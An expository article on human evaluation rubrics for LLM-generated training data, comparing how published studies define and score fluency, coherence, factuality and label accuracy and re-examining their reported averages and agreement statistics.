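# Human evaluation rubrics for LLM-generated training data: fluency, coherence, factuality and label accuracy

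## How people check generated training data

In human evaluation of generated training data, people read what a language model has written and score it against written instructions, usually before a second model learns from it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. When given a request, called a prompt, it writes an answer. When developers collect such answers to train or test another model, the collection is called generated data or, more commonly, synthetic data.

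Developers turned to generated training data because they need more text than people have written. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write instructions, dialogues, reasoning traces and entire corpora from which other models then learn. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased synthetic text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same validation loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Yet rephrased text alone brought no speed-up over web text, and textbook-style synthetic text alone gave notably worse results in many domains. Developers therefore need to check whether generated data helps or hurts.

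One way to check generated training data is to train a model on it and test the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, find that most evaluations do this, and that direct inspection of the data remains comparatively underdeveloped. But training takes time and money, and a disappointing result doesn't show which part of the data caused it. Reading the data answers a narrower question, but people can do it before paying for a training run.

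### Items, labels and rubrics

Each item in a classification dataset consists of a text and a label from a fixed list of categories. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, describe how a model produces such items for news topics and sentiment in four African languages. Their prompt contains the task, the language, the permitted labels, the output format and a few existing examples as seeds. Under its instructions, the model must not copy from the test data, invent named entities or translate an English template word for word. If the model cannot write a good example, it must return the single word ABSTAIN. Otherwise it returns a text with a proposed label, which nobody has yet confirmed.

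Suppose the permitted labels are joy, optimism, sadness and anger, and the prompt asks for an angry sentence. The model might return:

- Text: "The train to Canberra was two hours late again, and nobody at the station would say why."
- Label: anger

A second model can learn to label new sentences from a few thousand items like this. Generated items can also be rewrites of existing text. *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from labelled sentences, has a model rewrite them around recent news, and keeps the old labels. Its purpose is to refresh test datasets that models may already have seen in training, but the items and the check are of the same kind. Rewriting can introduce a different kind of label error, because a label that was right for the old sentence may not fit the new one.

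An instruction item pairs a request with an answer. For example:

- Instruction: "Explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats."
- Answer: "Water takes up more room when it freezes. A bucketful of solid ice therefore weighs less than a bucketful of water, and the lighter ice floats."

There is no list of categories in this case. The answer serves as the label because the second model learns to produce it.

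An annotator is a person who reads items and scores them. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word for a language model that attaches labels or writes answers, so the "annotator" in one paper may be the model being evaluated in another. Human annotators work from a rubric, the written instructions on what to score and what each score means. Each quality they score is a criterion, and each criterion has a scale, the set of scores an annotator may give. An anchor is the description attached to one point on the scale. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset of model answers to questions about scientific papers, the fluency criterion has a three-point scale, with the anchors "well-formed" for yes, "minor language issues" for minor, and "ungrammatical or disfluent" for no. Agreement is the extent to which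 annotators give the same item the same score.

### From prompt to score

Developers generate far more training data than they keep. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of multi-turn conversations about images to train models to stay safe over long exchanges. They started with about 105,000 candidate training dialogues and ended with 14,934.

Automatic filters do most of that cutting, since no team could read so much. One selection method in the study of African languages discards items that are too close to the test data, as well as items whose labels a simple program could guess from surface features such as length and stock words. It also has the generator rewrite each text so that the label should change, and discards the item if a small classifier's prediction doesn't change to match. Zhao and colleagues instead ask a language model whether the text conveys the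 intended emotion and whether it matches the news facts supplied for it, and they regenerate the item if either answer is no.

The team draws a sample of the remaining data for people to read, and sample sizes vary widely. Zhao and colleagues took 50 items at random. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports a random sample of 800 for SHAKTI, a collection of Hindi texts for testing whether software can tell machine writing from human writing.

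Next the team chooses and briefs its annotators. The five who scored the 50 items were computational linguistics researchers, trained beforehand to apply the rubric in the same way. Four native speakers evaluated the Hindi texts: two graduate students in computer science and two specialists in Hindi linguistics. In CAP, the person who wrote a question also scored the model's answers to it. The scorer therefore knew what a right answer looked like, but no second person gave an independent opinion.

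The annotators then score the items, each working alone if the team wants to measure agreement. Afterwards the team combines the scores, for instance by averaging over annotators and items, or by counting the items that a majority accepted. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* uses a three-point scale for fluency, a five-point scale for factuality, and a yes-or-no judgement for coherence, so a single average over the three would mean very little. Finally, the team either publishes the result or acts on it.

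Everyday practice is often much looser. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, all in the United States, between May and August 2024. The most common check was what the builders called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One inspected some examples every few weeks, and another scrolled through each new dataset to see whether it made sense and followed the instructions. They knew that different colleagues would look for different things, and some said that deadlines made validation a lower priority. The interviews are now more than two years old and cover few organisations, so they cannot establish how common this practice is today. A rubric would let colleagues compare their judgements, because they would all score the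 data on the same criteria.

### Certifying, rejecting, repairing

Teams use the scores in three ways, and each makes different demands on the check.

Some people want to certify a finished dataset. They score a sample, publish the result and leave the data unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues did. Readers are meant to apply the result to thousands of items that nobody read, so the sample has to be random and come from the final version.

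A team may instead want to reject or fix individual items. Checking a sample does little to help with that, because bad items that nobody reads stay in the dataset. *PlanningBench* (2026), a collection of generated planning problems, has annotators sort each problem they audit into one of four groups: usable as it is, usable after small edits, usable only after someone repairs the source information, and beyond repair. In the audited batch, 86.15% of the problems fell into the first two groups, 13.85% needed repairs to the source information, and none were beyond repair. These percentages describe the problems as the model wrote them, so the repaired dataset should be better.

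The remaining use is to find faults in the generator, usually in the prompt. Kapania and colleagues interviewed someone who had set up a model to play users of many social and cultural identities. On reading the output, this person found that "all the responses were about tacos". The prompt contained a single example, which mentioned Mexican food, and it had overridden everything else. Finding the cause required someone to read the texts, notice the pattern and trace it to the prompt, because an average score would not have revealed it. Deleting the taco responses one by one would have left the fault in place.

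Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call*, a dataset that teaches models when to call an outside tool, such as a weather service, and when to ask a follow-up question or admit that they cannot help. After each revision of the prompts that generated the data, they read about a tenth of the output, 50 items of each type, and adjusted the prompts again. Their rubric was a checklist of every error they had noticed in early versions. The final prompts address several of these errors. One prompt, for example, forbids follow-up questions that ask the user to confirm something already stated, though the model still wrote 3 of them in the last 50.

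For that last round, Ross and colleagues report an overall quality of 94% for 150 answers and 82% for 100 questions. But their checklist records only 3 faults among the answers and 9 among the questions, so at least 98% of the answers and 91% of the questions were sound. The published percentages match these counts only if the faults are divided by the 50 items of the one type in which they occurred. The error understates the dataset's quality and means that the 82% isn't comparable with figures from other papers.

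SaFeR-Steer describes the same cycle of reading and revising. Hu and colleagues had annotators inspect a small pilot batch, refined the generation rules, and inspected a pre-release batch. They then generated the data at large scale and sampled each of the three final parts of the dataset.

| Batch | Dialogues sampled | Unanimous verdicts | Dialogues that split the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | 81% | 19 |
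| Pre-release | 100 | 89% | 11 |
| Final: supervised fine-tuning | 500 | 91% | 45 |
| Final: reinforcement learning | 100 | 93% | 7 |
| Final: test set | 100 | 92% | 8 |

The third column shows the percentage of dialogues on which all three annotators agreed, not the percentage they judged good. Each annotator judged, yes or no, whether a dialogue resembled a plausible real-world conversation. Unanimous agreement counts whether the answer was yes or no, so a batch in which all three annotators rejected every dialogue would score 100%.

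The annotators were therefore unanimous more often on the final data than on the pilot. This is probably largely because the team revised the rules after looking at the pilot, and the refined rules produced more clearly plausible dialogues. But the annotators may also have grown used to the question, and the percentages would be the same if some of the additional unanimous judgments were rejections. Hu and colleagues could have settled the matter by also reporting the share of dialogues that all three annotators accepted.

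### Why the same four criteria return

Plausibility is a sensible criterion when the data has to imitate real conversations. Other evaluations use more general criteria, often fluency, coherence, factuality and label accuracy. Zhao and colleagues score all four. The Hindi study uses the first three but replaces label accuracy with a guess at whether a human or a machine wrote the text. CAP evaluates factual correctness and fluency.

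The four recur because they cover different relations. Fluency (is the language grammatical and natural?) and coherence (do the parts fit together logically, and is the point clear?) concern the text by itself. Factuality concerns the text and the world, since it asks whether what the text states is true. Label accuracy concerns the pairing of the text with its label, or of an instruction with its answer. An item can pass any three of these and fail the remaining one, as small changes to the sentence about the train will show:

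- "Train to Canberra two hour late again, and nobody at station would saying why." The label anger still fits and the sense is plain, but the item fails on fluency.
- "The train to Canberra was two hours late again. Tea contains caffeine. Nobody at the station would say why." Each sentence is good English and the one about tea is true, but they do not belong together. The item fails on coherence.
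- "The train to Canberra, the largest city in Australia, was two hours late again, and nobody at the station would say why." Sydney is far larger, so the item fails on factuality.
- The original sentence, with the label joy. Nothing is wrong with the text, and an annotator who saw only the text would pass it.

*MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of faulty mathematics problems that models wrote on request, sorts defects in the questions into bad expression, missing conditions, contradictory conditions and unrealistic content, and treats errors in the answers as a separate category. Many of the questions had more than one defect, which is a reason to score each criterion separately. Ha Xuan and colleagues, who use a language model as the judge, record whether the label is correct on its own but combine fluency, factuality and fit to the task into a single quality rating. Readers cannot tell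 from a low rating whether to correct the grammar or the facts.

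## A four-criterion rubric and its published results

Zhao and colleagues score the four criteria separately and publish all their anchors with the results, so readers can check the rubric against the numbers. They adapted the rubric from one for exam questions that Ying, Cao and colleagues wrote a year earlier in *Have Seen Me Before?* (2024).

### A rubric for exam questions

Test questions often leak into language models' training data, and a model that has already seen a question may score higher than its ability warrants. Ying and colleagues set out to replace leaked questions with new ones. They started with ten question sets from two widely used benchmarks, BIG-bench and MMLU, on subjects ranging from basketball to international law.

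ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the replacement questions and their answers in two ways. In "mimicking", ChatGPT received an existing question and wrote a similar one. For example, a question about whether the sentence "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible became the same question about "Jamal Murray made 10 three-pointers in a row". In "extending", GPT-4 received only a subject, such as a player's name or a law of physics, and wrote questions at four cognitive levels, from remembering facts to evaluating a claim.

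Five senior researchers in computational linguistics, all trained beforehand, scored 120 mimicked and 60 extended questions. They rated fluency, coherence and clarity, and answer accuracy, each from 1 to 3. An answer scores 3 for accuracy if it is completely right and fits the question, and 2 if it is partly wrong or leaves out something important. It scores 1 if it is seriously wrong or misleading, if it doesn't address the question, or if none of the options is correct. For the extended questions, the annotators also rated from 1 to 3 how well each question matched its intended cognitive level.

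Ying and colleagues report the full-score rate, which is the share of ratings that reached 3, followed by an agreement rate:

| Questions | Fluency | Coherence | Answer accuracy | Cognitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicked | 94.7% / 95.7% | 94.4% / 94.0% | 86.7% / 82.8% | not scored |
| Extended | 98.3% / 100% | 96.7% / 96.7% | 92.7% / 82.0% | 98.3% / 100% |

Answer accuracy has the lowest full-score rate in both rows, even though a program or the model itself had already filtered out mimicked questions with wrong answers. This is unsurprising, since a model can write a clear question about medicine without being able to answer it correctly.

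Agreement was also lowest for answer accuracy, possibly because computational linguists were judging answers in medicine, law and econometrics. The middle anchor may also have lowered agreement. Eight of the ten original sets are multiple choice, and it is hard to see how an answer such as "option B" could be partly wrong.

Ying and colleagues do not define their agreement rate, and neither of the two obvious definitions fits the 82.0% they report for extended answers. It can't be the share of questions on which all five annotators agreed, because 49 out of 60 is 81.7% and 50 out of 60 is 83.3%. It also can't be the share of annotator pairs who gave the same score. A full-score rate of 92.7% leaves only 22 of the 300 ratings below 3. Those 22 can produce at most 88 disagreements among the 600 pairs, so at least 85% of the pairs must have agreed. The agreement rates are therefore best read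 as a rough ranking of the criteria.

### The four-criterion version

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to replace leaked test items, but they worked with classification data. They updated five existing datasets:

- Emotion, Irony and Stance consist of tweets. The labels are an emotion, the presence or absence of irony, and an attitude towards a given target.
- MRPC consists of pairs of sentences, with a label for whether the two are equivalent in meaning.
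- RTE also consists of pairs, with a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first.

Both rubrics were thus meant for data that keeps benchmarks up to date, but the five datasets also have training splits. In total, they contain 15,305 training items and 5,318 test items. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the updated data to simulate leaks, not to build better classifiers. The rubric and the types of error would be the same for a dataset intended only for training.

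They copied the anchors for fluency and coherence almost word for word from Ying and colleagues. Label accuracy, which they simply call accuracy, descends from the rating of a question's cognitive level. Factuality comes from another part of the older guidelines, for scoring the answers that models gave to the new questions. Both of these criteria originally had three scores, and Zhao and colleagues cut them to two. The complete rubric, in paraphrase, is:

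| Criterion | Score | When annotators give it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1 | Several errors in grammar or spelling make the text hard to read and understand. |
| | 2 | A few such errors disturb the reader slightly, but the meaning is still understandable. |
| | 3 | The text is free of errors, natural and easy to understand. |
| Coherence | 1 | The text has no logical structure and is so disorganised that readers struggle to understand it. |
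| | 2 | The text has a basic structure and a fairly clear theme, but it is indirect or vague in places. |
| | 3 | The text is well structured, logical and direct, and its theme or argument comes across. |
| Factuality | 0 | The text contains several factual errors or significant inaccuracies, which make it misleading or incorrect. |
| | 1 | Everything in the text is accurate, and the annotator has verified it. |
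| Label accuracy | 0 | The label does not match the text, or it is misleading. |
| | 1 | The label matches the text. |

Some of the copied wording is awkward. Coherence still depends on whether "the question" is logically clear, although the annotators were reading tweets and pairs of sentences.

The five annotators scored 50 items that had already passed the automatic check for factual errors and unsuitable labels, so their scores apply to filtered data. Without that check, data generated with the same prompts would probably score lower, especially on factuality and label accuracy.

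Zhao and colleagues report the average score for each criterion, with one kappa per dataset as the measure of agreement:

| Measure | Emotion | Irony | Stance | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1–3) | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Coherence (1–3) | 2.55 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 2.92 | 2.86 |
| Factuality (0–1) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
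| Kappa | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method generates high-quality data. The fluency scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish one dataset from another.

Coherence for Emotion is weaker than its average of 2.55 suggests, because the scale runs from 1 to 3. Between 55% and 77.5% of the ratings were 3s, compared with 94.4% and 96.7% for the exam questions. The lower bound assumes that all the remaining ratings were 2s, and the upper bound assumes that they were all 1s.

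All three tweet datasets scored lower on coherence than the two datasets of sentence pairs. The rewriting may have harmed the tweets, because a news event is hard to fit into a short personal message without making it vague. The anchors may also be too strict for tweets, since many good ones have no clear structure or argument. Scoring some of the original tweets with the same rubric would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

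### An item between two anchors

The factuality scores depend on how annotators treat small errors. Consider an invented item for the Emotion dataset:

- Text: "Argentina won the World Cup on 17 December 2022 and I can't stop smiling"
- Label: joy

Three of the criteria are easy to score. The sentence is natural and free of errors, so it gets 3 for fluency. It is clear and its parts belong together, so it also gets 3 for coherence. Someone who can't stop smiling is presumably joyful, so the label gets 1 for accuracy.

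But Argentina won the final on 18 December. The item doesn't fit the description of 1 for factuality, which requires everything in the text to be accurate. It doesn't fit the description of 0 either, because it contains only one error, and a date that is off by one day is hardly a significant inaccuracy. A strict annotator would choose 0 and a lenient one 1, and neither would be clearly wrong.

The problem arose when Zhao and colleagues reduced the scale to two scores. Their definition of factuality still describes three levels, but the middle one no longer has a score: text with multiple errors, generally correct text with minor errors, and entirely accurate text. On the three-point scale that Ying and colleagues used for models' answers, the World Cup item would have received a 2.

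This fault makes the results ambiguous. A factuality score of 0.98 means that annotators found no error at all in 98% of ratings if they were strict, but only that they found no serious error if they were lenient. In the lenient case, any number of items could contain a wrong date or a misspelt name, which is a real possibility because the system rewrites each item around recent news.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some invented information may remain, and argue from the human scores that its effect on most evaluations is negligible. For Emotion, this is reasonable on either reading, since a wrong date doesn't change the speaker's emotion. But anyone using the same texts to teach a model about current events would need to know how the annotators treated minor errors.

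### Which reporting errors matter

Some of the inconsistencies in the paper are harmless. In the main text, Zhao and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 2 for fluency and coherence, but the guidelines in the appendix use 1 to 3. The annotators must have used the second scale, because an average of 2.99 is impossible on the first. The main text also mistakenly places every kappa between 0.70 and 0.85. The value for MRPC is 0.86, which doesn't weaken any conclusion.

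More importantly, Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the annotators scored 50 items in total or 50 from each dataset. If they scored 50 in total, each dataset's scores would be based on about ten items.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, use arithmetic to check whether a reported average is possible. An average of whole-number scores can take only certain values. For example, 28 people can't have an average score of 5.19, because a total of 145 points gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21. They applied the test to 71 psychology articles and found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of them.

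The same reasoning applies to the averages of 2.99. An average below 3 means that the annotators took off at least one point. With N ratings, one lost point lowers the average by 1/N, and the result rounds to 2.99 only if N is at least 67. Five annotators need at least 14 items to produce that many ratings. Emotion, Stance and RTE all have a fluency score of 2.99, and Irony's factuality score of 0.99 leads to the same minimum. These four datasets alone would need at least 56 items, which is more than 50. So unless the averages are wrong, the annotators scored 50 items from each dataset, or 250 in total. Fifty items per dataset is much better than ten, but still leaves a wide margin of error.

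The most serious problem is that Zhao and colleagues use a single kappa for all four criteria and do not explain how they combined the criteria. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Zhao and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

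Suppose that they put all the scores into one calculation. Kappa would then be high even if the annotators had no agreement beyond chance on any criterion. For Emotion, imagine that each annotator gives 3 for coherence to a random 55% of the items and 2 to the rest, which produces the published average of 2.55. Imagine that they scatter their lower scores on the other criteria at random too, again matching the published averages. The calculation then goes as follows:

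1. Two annotators give the same score 98% of the time for fluency, 50.5% for coherence, 96% for factuality and 89% for label accuracy. The average observed agreement is 83.3%.
2. Over all four criteria together, 38.5% of the scores are 3s, 11.5% are 2s, 48% are 1s and 2% are 0s. Two scores drawn at random from this mixture match 39.2% of the time, so this is the agreement expected by chance.
3. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392), or about 0.73.

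Zhao and colleagues report 0.73 for Emotion. The value is high because nearly all fluency scores are 3s and nearly all factuality scores are 1s, so annotators will match on both criteria almost regardless of what they read. But 3s and 1s each make up less than half of the combined scores, so the formula treats these matches as unlikely to happen by chance.

The other datasets give similar results:

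| Dataset | Published kappa | Kappa from random scoring, with all criteria combined |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Irony | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Stance | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MRPC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RTE | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Zhao and colleagues probably combined the scores, in which case the annotators agreed about individual items only slightly more than they would by chance. They may instead have calculated a kappa for each criterion and averaged the four. The same values would then indicate substantial agreement, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for all five to match this closely.

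That would change how to read the label accuracy of 0.94 for Emotion. Five annotators rated 50 items, and they rejected the label in about 15 of the 250 ratings. If they agreed with one another, all five could have rejected the same three mislabelled items. If they didn't, the rejections could be spread over 15 items, one each, and a majority vote would accept every label in the sample. A developer can't tell from the average whether any labels need correcting.

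Publishing agreement separately for each criterion avoids the problem of combined scores. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a set of generated sentences, which annotators rated from 1 to 5 for grammar, fluency and adequacy (whether the meaning is clear and logical). The agreement rates are 99.8%, 97.7% and 97.2%. The paper clearly defines agreement as two annotators' scores differing by at most one point, but this definition is generous when almost every score is 4 or 5. Given the published average and spread for adequacy, and assuming no scores below 3, two annotators whose ratings were unrelated would still agree on roughly 96% of the sentences.

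## Scoring fluency and coherence

The annotators of those sentences scored grammar and fluency separately, whereas Zhao and colleagues count grammatical errors under fluency. Both choices are reasonable, but the two fluency scores measure different things.

### What annotators judge

A rubric may ask about any of several qualities under the two names. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, define the main ones roughly like this:

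| Quality | What the annotator judges |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Is the text free of grammatical errors? |
| Naturalness | Would a native speaker be likely to write this in the situation? |
| Readability | Can the reader get through it without going back to reread? |
| Clarity | Is the meaning easy to grasp? |
| Cohesion | Do grammar and word choice link the parts? |
| Order | Does the information come in the right sequence? |
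| Coherence | Does the content form a well-structured, logical and meaningful whole? |

Fluency usually covers grammaticality and naturalness, while coherence covers order and logic. Readability and clarity could go under either, since a badly built sentence and a badly built argument can both confuse a reader. In the rubric by Zhao and colleagues, a text must be easy to understand to get full marks for fluency and direct to get full marks for coherence, so a vague sentence can lose points on both.

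Still, as with the variants of the train sentence, a text can do well on one criterion and badly on the other:

- Fluent but incoherent: "The hotel was silent all night, so the noise kept us awake. We can't wait to go back, because we hated every minute."
- Coherent but not fluent: "Hotel have much noise in night, so we not sleep. In morning we ask for other room and they gives us one."

In a dialogue, coherence also includes consistency from one turn to the next, and good grammar can make a lapse harder to notice. He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, had ChatGPT write conversations to train search systems. In one example, where every sentence is grammatical, the assistant tells the user to start finding the "salary range percentile" by subtracting the lowest salary for a job from the highest. A few turns later, the user asks whether there is a specific formula, and the assistant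 says there is none. The annotators scored such conversations for fluency, relevance to a source passage and consistency with that passage, but not for consistency among the assistant's own answers.

### One name for fifteen criteria

Howcroft and colleagues examined 165 papers with human evaluations, all from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers reported 478 evaluations of individual criteria, using 204 different names for the criteria. After grouping the evaluations that seemed to measure the same thing, the team found 71 distinct criteria. They often had to infer what a paper had measured, because the papers defined no criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations and didn't give the question put to annotators for 311.

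In the papers Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, "fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria (possibly 14, since the published list repeats one entry), more than any other term. Some papers used it to mean grammaticality, others readability or resemblance to human writing, and one variant combined coherence with two further qualities. "Coherence" had eight meanings, one of which was fluency plus grammaticality, so each term has sometimes included the other. Howcroft and colleagues' own definition of fluency, that a text "flows well" and isn't a string of unconnected parts, is closer to coherence than to grammar.

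These counts involve a lot of judgement. When nine of the researchers independently classified the same papers in a trial, their agreement on the criterion was only 0.12, on a measure that, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. The five who agreed best reached 0.25. The researchers revised their guidelines once more before the final count, but another team might well get a number other than 71. The finding about missing definitions is more reliable, because it is much easier to see whether a paper contains a definition than to work out what it measured.

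One response is QCET, a taxonomy of quality criteria that Belz and other researchers published in 2024 and 2025. It provides standard names and definitions to which a team can match its own criteria, so that readers can tell which evaluations are comparable.

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) left fluency out of their rubric for explanations, such as a model's reasons for choosing an answer in a reading test. They found that studies of machine translation almost never gave annotators a proper definition of fluency. The one usable definition they found covered correct grammar, lack of repetition, common usage and clear meaning, which overlapped with their criteria for grammaticality and conciseness. They wanted criteria that didn't overlap, so they kept those two and dropped fluency.

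The rubric asks three yes-or-no questions about language (grammaticality, word choice and cohesion) and three about content (conciseness, appropriateness and coherence). Two more questions, on plausibility and clarity of stance, apply only to more elaborate explanations. Two experts and GPT-4o used the rubric to evaluate 920 explanations written by people and six language models.

Few explanations were bad. The bad ones that models wrote failed mainly on conciseness, which was a problem in about 97% of those from open models and 99% of those from closed models. Grammar and cohesion were rarely at fault. The bad ones that people wrote failed mostly on coherence. With only a single fluency score, annotators could have overlooked the models' wordiness or marked it down, depending on what each took fluency to mean.

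### Two five-point scales

Even with the same name and the same range, scores may not be comparable, because the anchors can differ. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, describe a very large collection of generated text in ten Indian languages, meant for the first stage of training a language model. Their scale for grammar and readability runs from 1 to 5, as does the fluency scale in AnnoLLM:

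| Score | Fluency in AnnoLLM | Grammar and readability in BhashaKritika |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readers cannot understand the conversation, and no part of it is fluent. | The text is hard to read, with grammar problems and awkward phrasing. |
| 2 | Readers cannot understand the conversation, but some parts are fluent. | No description |
| 3 | Readers can understand the conversation to some extent, but it has many grammatical errors. | The text is understandable, with minor flaws. |
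| 4 | Readers can understand the conversation, but it has several grammatical errors. | No description |
| 5 | The conversation is extremely fluent and has no grammatical errors. | The grammar is flawless and the structure fluent. |

The AnnoLLM scale mixes comprehension with grammar. The lowest two scores depend on whether readers can understand the conversation, and the highest two on how many errors it contains. A conversation with one small slip has no obvious score, because it has too few errors for a 4 and too many for a 5. The scale also doesn't cover language that is correct but stilted, so most annotators would probably give it a 5.

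The BhashaKritika scale is stricter than AnnoLLM's. A text with minor flaws gets a 3 in BhashaKritika, whereas a conversation with several errors can get a 4 in AnnoLLM. Writing that averages 3.5 in BhashaKritika could therefore be as good as writing that averages 4.5 in AnnoLLM. BhashaKritika annotators also have to decide for themselves what 2 and 4 mean.

Manoj and colleagues score coherence only as part of "overall generation quality", along with structure, flow and the quality of the title. A text can score 1 on this criterion for being dull. In their translation guidelines, fluency counts under two criteria. "Native-like fluency" earns a 5 for grammar and readability, and fluency and style has its own criterion.

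### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly all items get the top score, so the scale no longer separates them. In AnnoLLM, three annotators scored 100 random conversations, which gave 300 ratings for each criterion:

| Score | Fluency | Relevance to the passage | Consistency with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 132 | 144 |
| 3 | 0 | 163 | 140 |
| 4 | 3 | not on the scale | not on the scale |
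| 5 | 297 | not on the scale | not on the scale |

The average fluency score is 4.99. The annotators who gave these scores awarded full marks for consistency in fewer than half of their ratings, so they were not simply generous. ChatGPT wrote fluent English in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues published fluency scores in 2025 that are just as close to the maximum.

The scale itself contributes to the effect. Three of its five points describe conversations that are hard to understand or full of errors, which a strong generator rarely writes in English. Conversations that differ in other ways, such as having stiff or lively prose, all score 5.

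Scores this high are of little use for comparing generators. If one generator falls short of full marks in 1% of ratings and another in 2%, a team would need about 2,300 independent ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test. The scores are also of almost no use for assessing the annotators. In AnnoLLM, kappa for fluency is 1 if the three 4s all went to the same conversation, but slightly below 0 if they went to three different ones.

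Fluency can still be a quick check for broken output, such as text that stops mid-sentence. But an average fluency score of 4.99 is not evidence that a dataset is better than competing datasets.

### Where fluency still varies

Generators are less reliable in languages with little training data. Indian languages together make up less than 1% of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. To choose generators for each language, Manoj and colleagues had annotators score the output of six models without knowing which model had written it. These are some of the scores for grammar and readability when the models wrote directly in the target language:

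| Model | Average of ten languages | Hindi | Punjabi | Kannada | Oriya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3 | 3.62 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Krutrim-2 | 3.18 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.01 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the scores for single languages are whole tenths, and the few exceptions are ninths, so each probably comes from only nine or ten ratings. With so few ratings, the small differences in Hindi mean nothing. The scores of 1.0 are more informative, because an average can only be 1.0 if every rating was the lowest possible. Manoj and colleagues did not use Gemma-3 for Kannada or Oriya, but used it for six other languages, including Hindi and Punjabi. Its overall average of 3.01 would have hidden this pattern by making the model look mediocre in every language.

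The strict anchors may explain why even the better scores are well below 5, but they can't explain the gaps between models in the same language, since all the models were scored on the same scale. Comparisons between languages are less reliable, because the annotators for one language may have been harsher than those for another.

In Oriya, Gemma-3 also scored 1.0 for faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality and factual accuracy. People can hardly judge the logic or facts of a text they cannot read, so the other scores add little information when fluency is this low.

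Dialogues also score below the maximum, at least for naturalness. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) had language models tutor a mathematics student simulated by a language model. Three annotators rated the naturalness of 200 dialogues from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.42. The tutors were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

Lee and colleagues treat this figure as only descriptive because their annotators agreed weakly about naturalness. The team had also filtered the dialogues, and for half of the sample it had removed those in which the speakers badly confused their roles. Unfiltered dialogues would probably score lower. The tutoring lasted only three to five turns, so the result shows that simulated speakers can sound unnatural in a short exchange, but not whether naturalness declines as a dialogue gets longer.

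### Coherence, truth and difficulty

Annotators can separate coherence from fluency, judging by the scores for Marathi in BhashaKritika. LLaMA-3.3's texts, written directly in Marathi, scored 3.9 for grammar and readability but 2.7 for overall quality. Gemma-3's texts, written in English and then translated, scored 2.2 and 3.6 on the same measures. Overall quality covers more than coherence, but structure and flow are a large part of it.

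Separating coherence from truth is harder, although the two are independent in principle. "Ice is heavier than water, so it sinks, and ponds freeze from the bottom up" is false throughout, yet each part follows from the one before. Howcroft and colleagues accordingly put coherence and truth in separate branches of their classification.

Annotators sometimes need factual knowledge to judge coherence. The sentence "She had a viral infection, so the doctor prescribed an antibiotic" reads smoothly, and only someone who knows that antibiotics do not work against viruses will object to the word "so". The rubric has to specify whether such an error counts against coherence, factuality or both.

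In Malayalam, translated texts from LLaMA-3.3 scored 2.0 for overall quality and 3.8 for factual accuracy, so annotators will credit a badly organised text with accurate facts. The reverse is rare. Across all six models, ten languages and both ways of writing, overall quality never exceeds factual accuracy by more than half a point. The published scores don't show why. Perhaps the models seldom wrote well-organised falsehoods, or perhaps annotators who noticed false statements also marked down the organisation.

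*Rubrik's Cube* can't show whether judgements of coherence and plausibility are related. Its evaluators stop as soon as an explanation fails one of the six basic criteria, so an incoherent explanation never gets a plausibility score. The paper might otherwise have provided better evidence, because Galvan-Sosa and colleagues kept explanations of wrong answers and scored coherence separately from plausibility.

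Difficult subject matter causes a similar problem, because a proof in advanced algebra can be coherent and still baffle most readers. The rubric by Zhao and colleagues gives a text 1 for coherence if it is so disorganised that readers struggle to understand it. An annotator who lacks the background may mistake their own confusion for disorganisation. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues reduce this risk by having evaluators identify the intended audience before they score anything.

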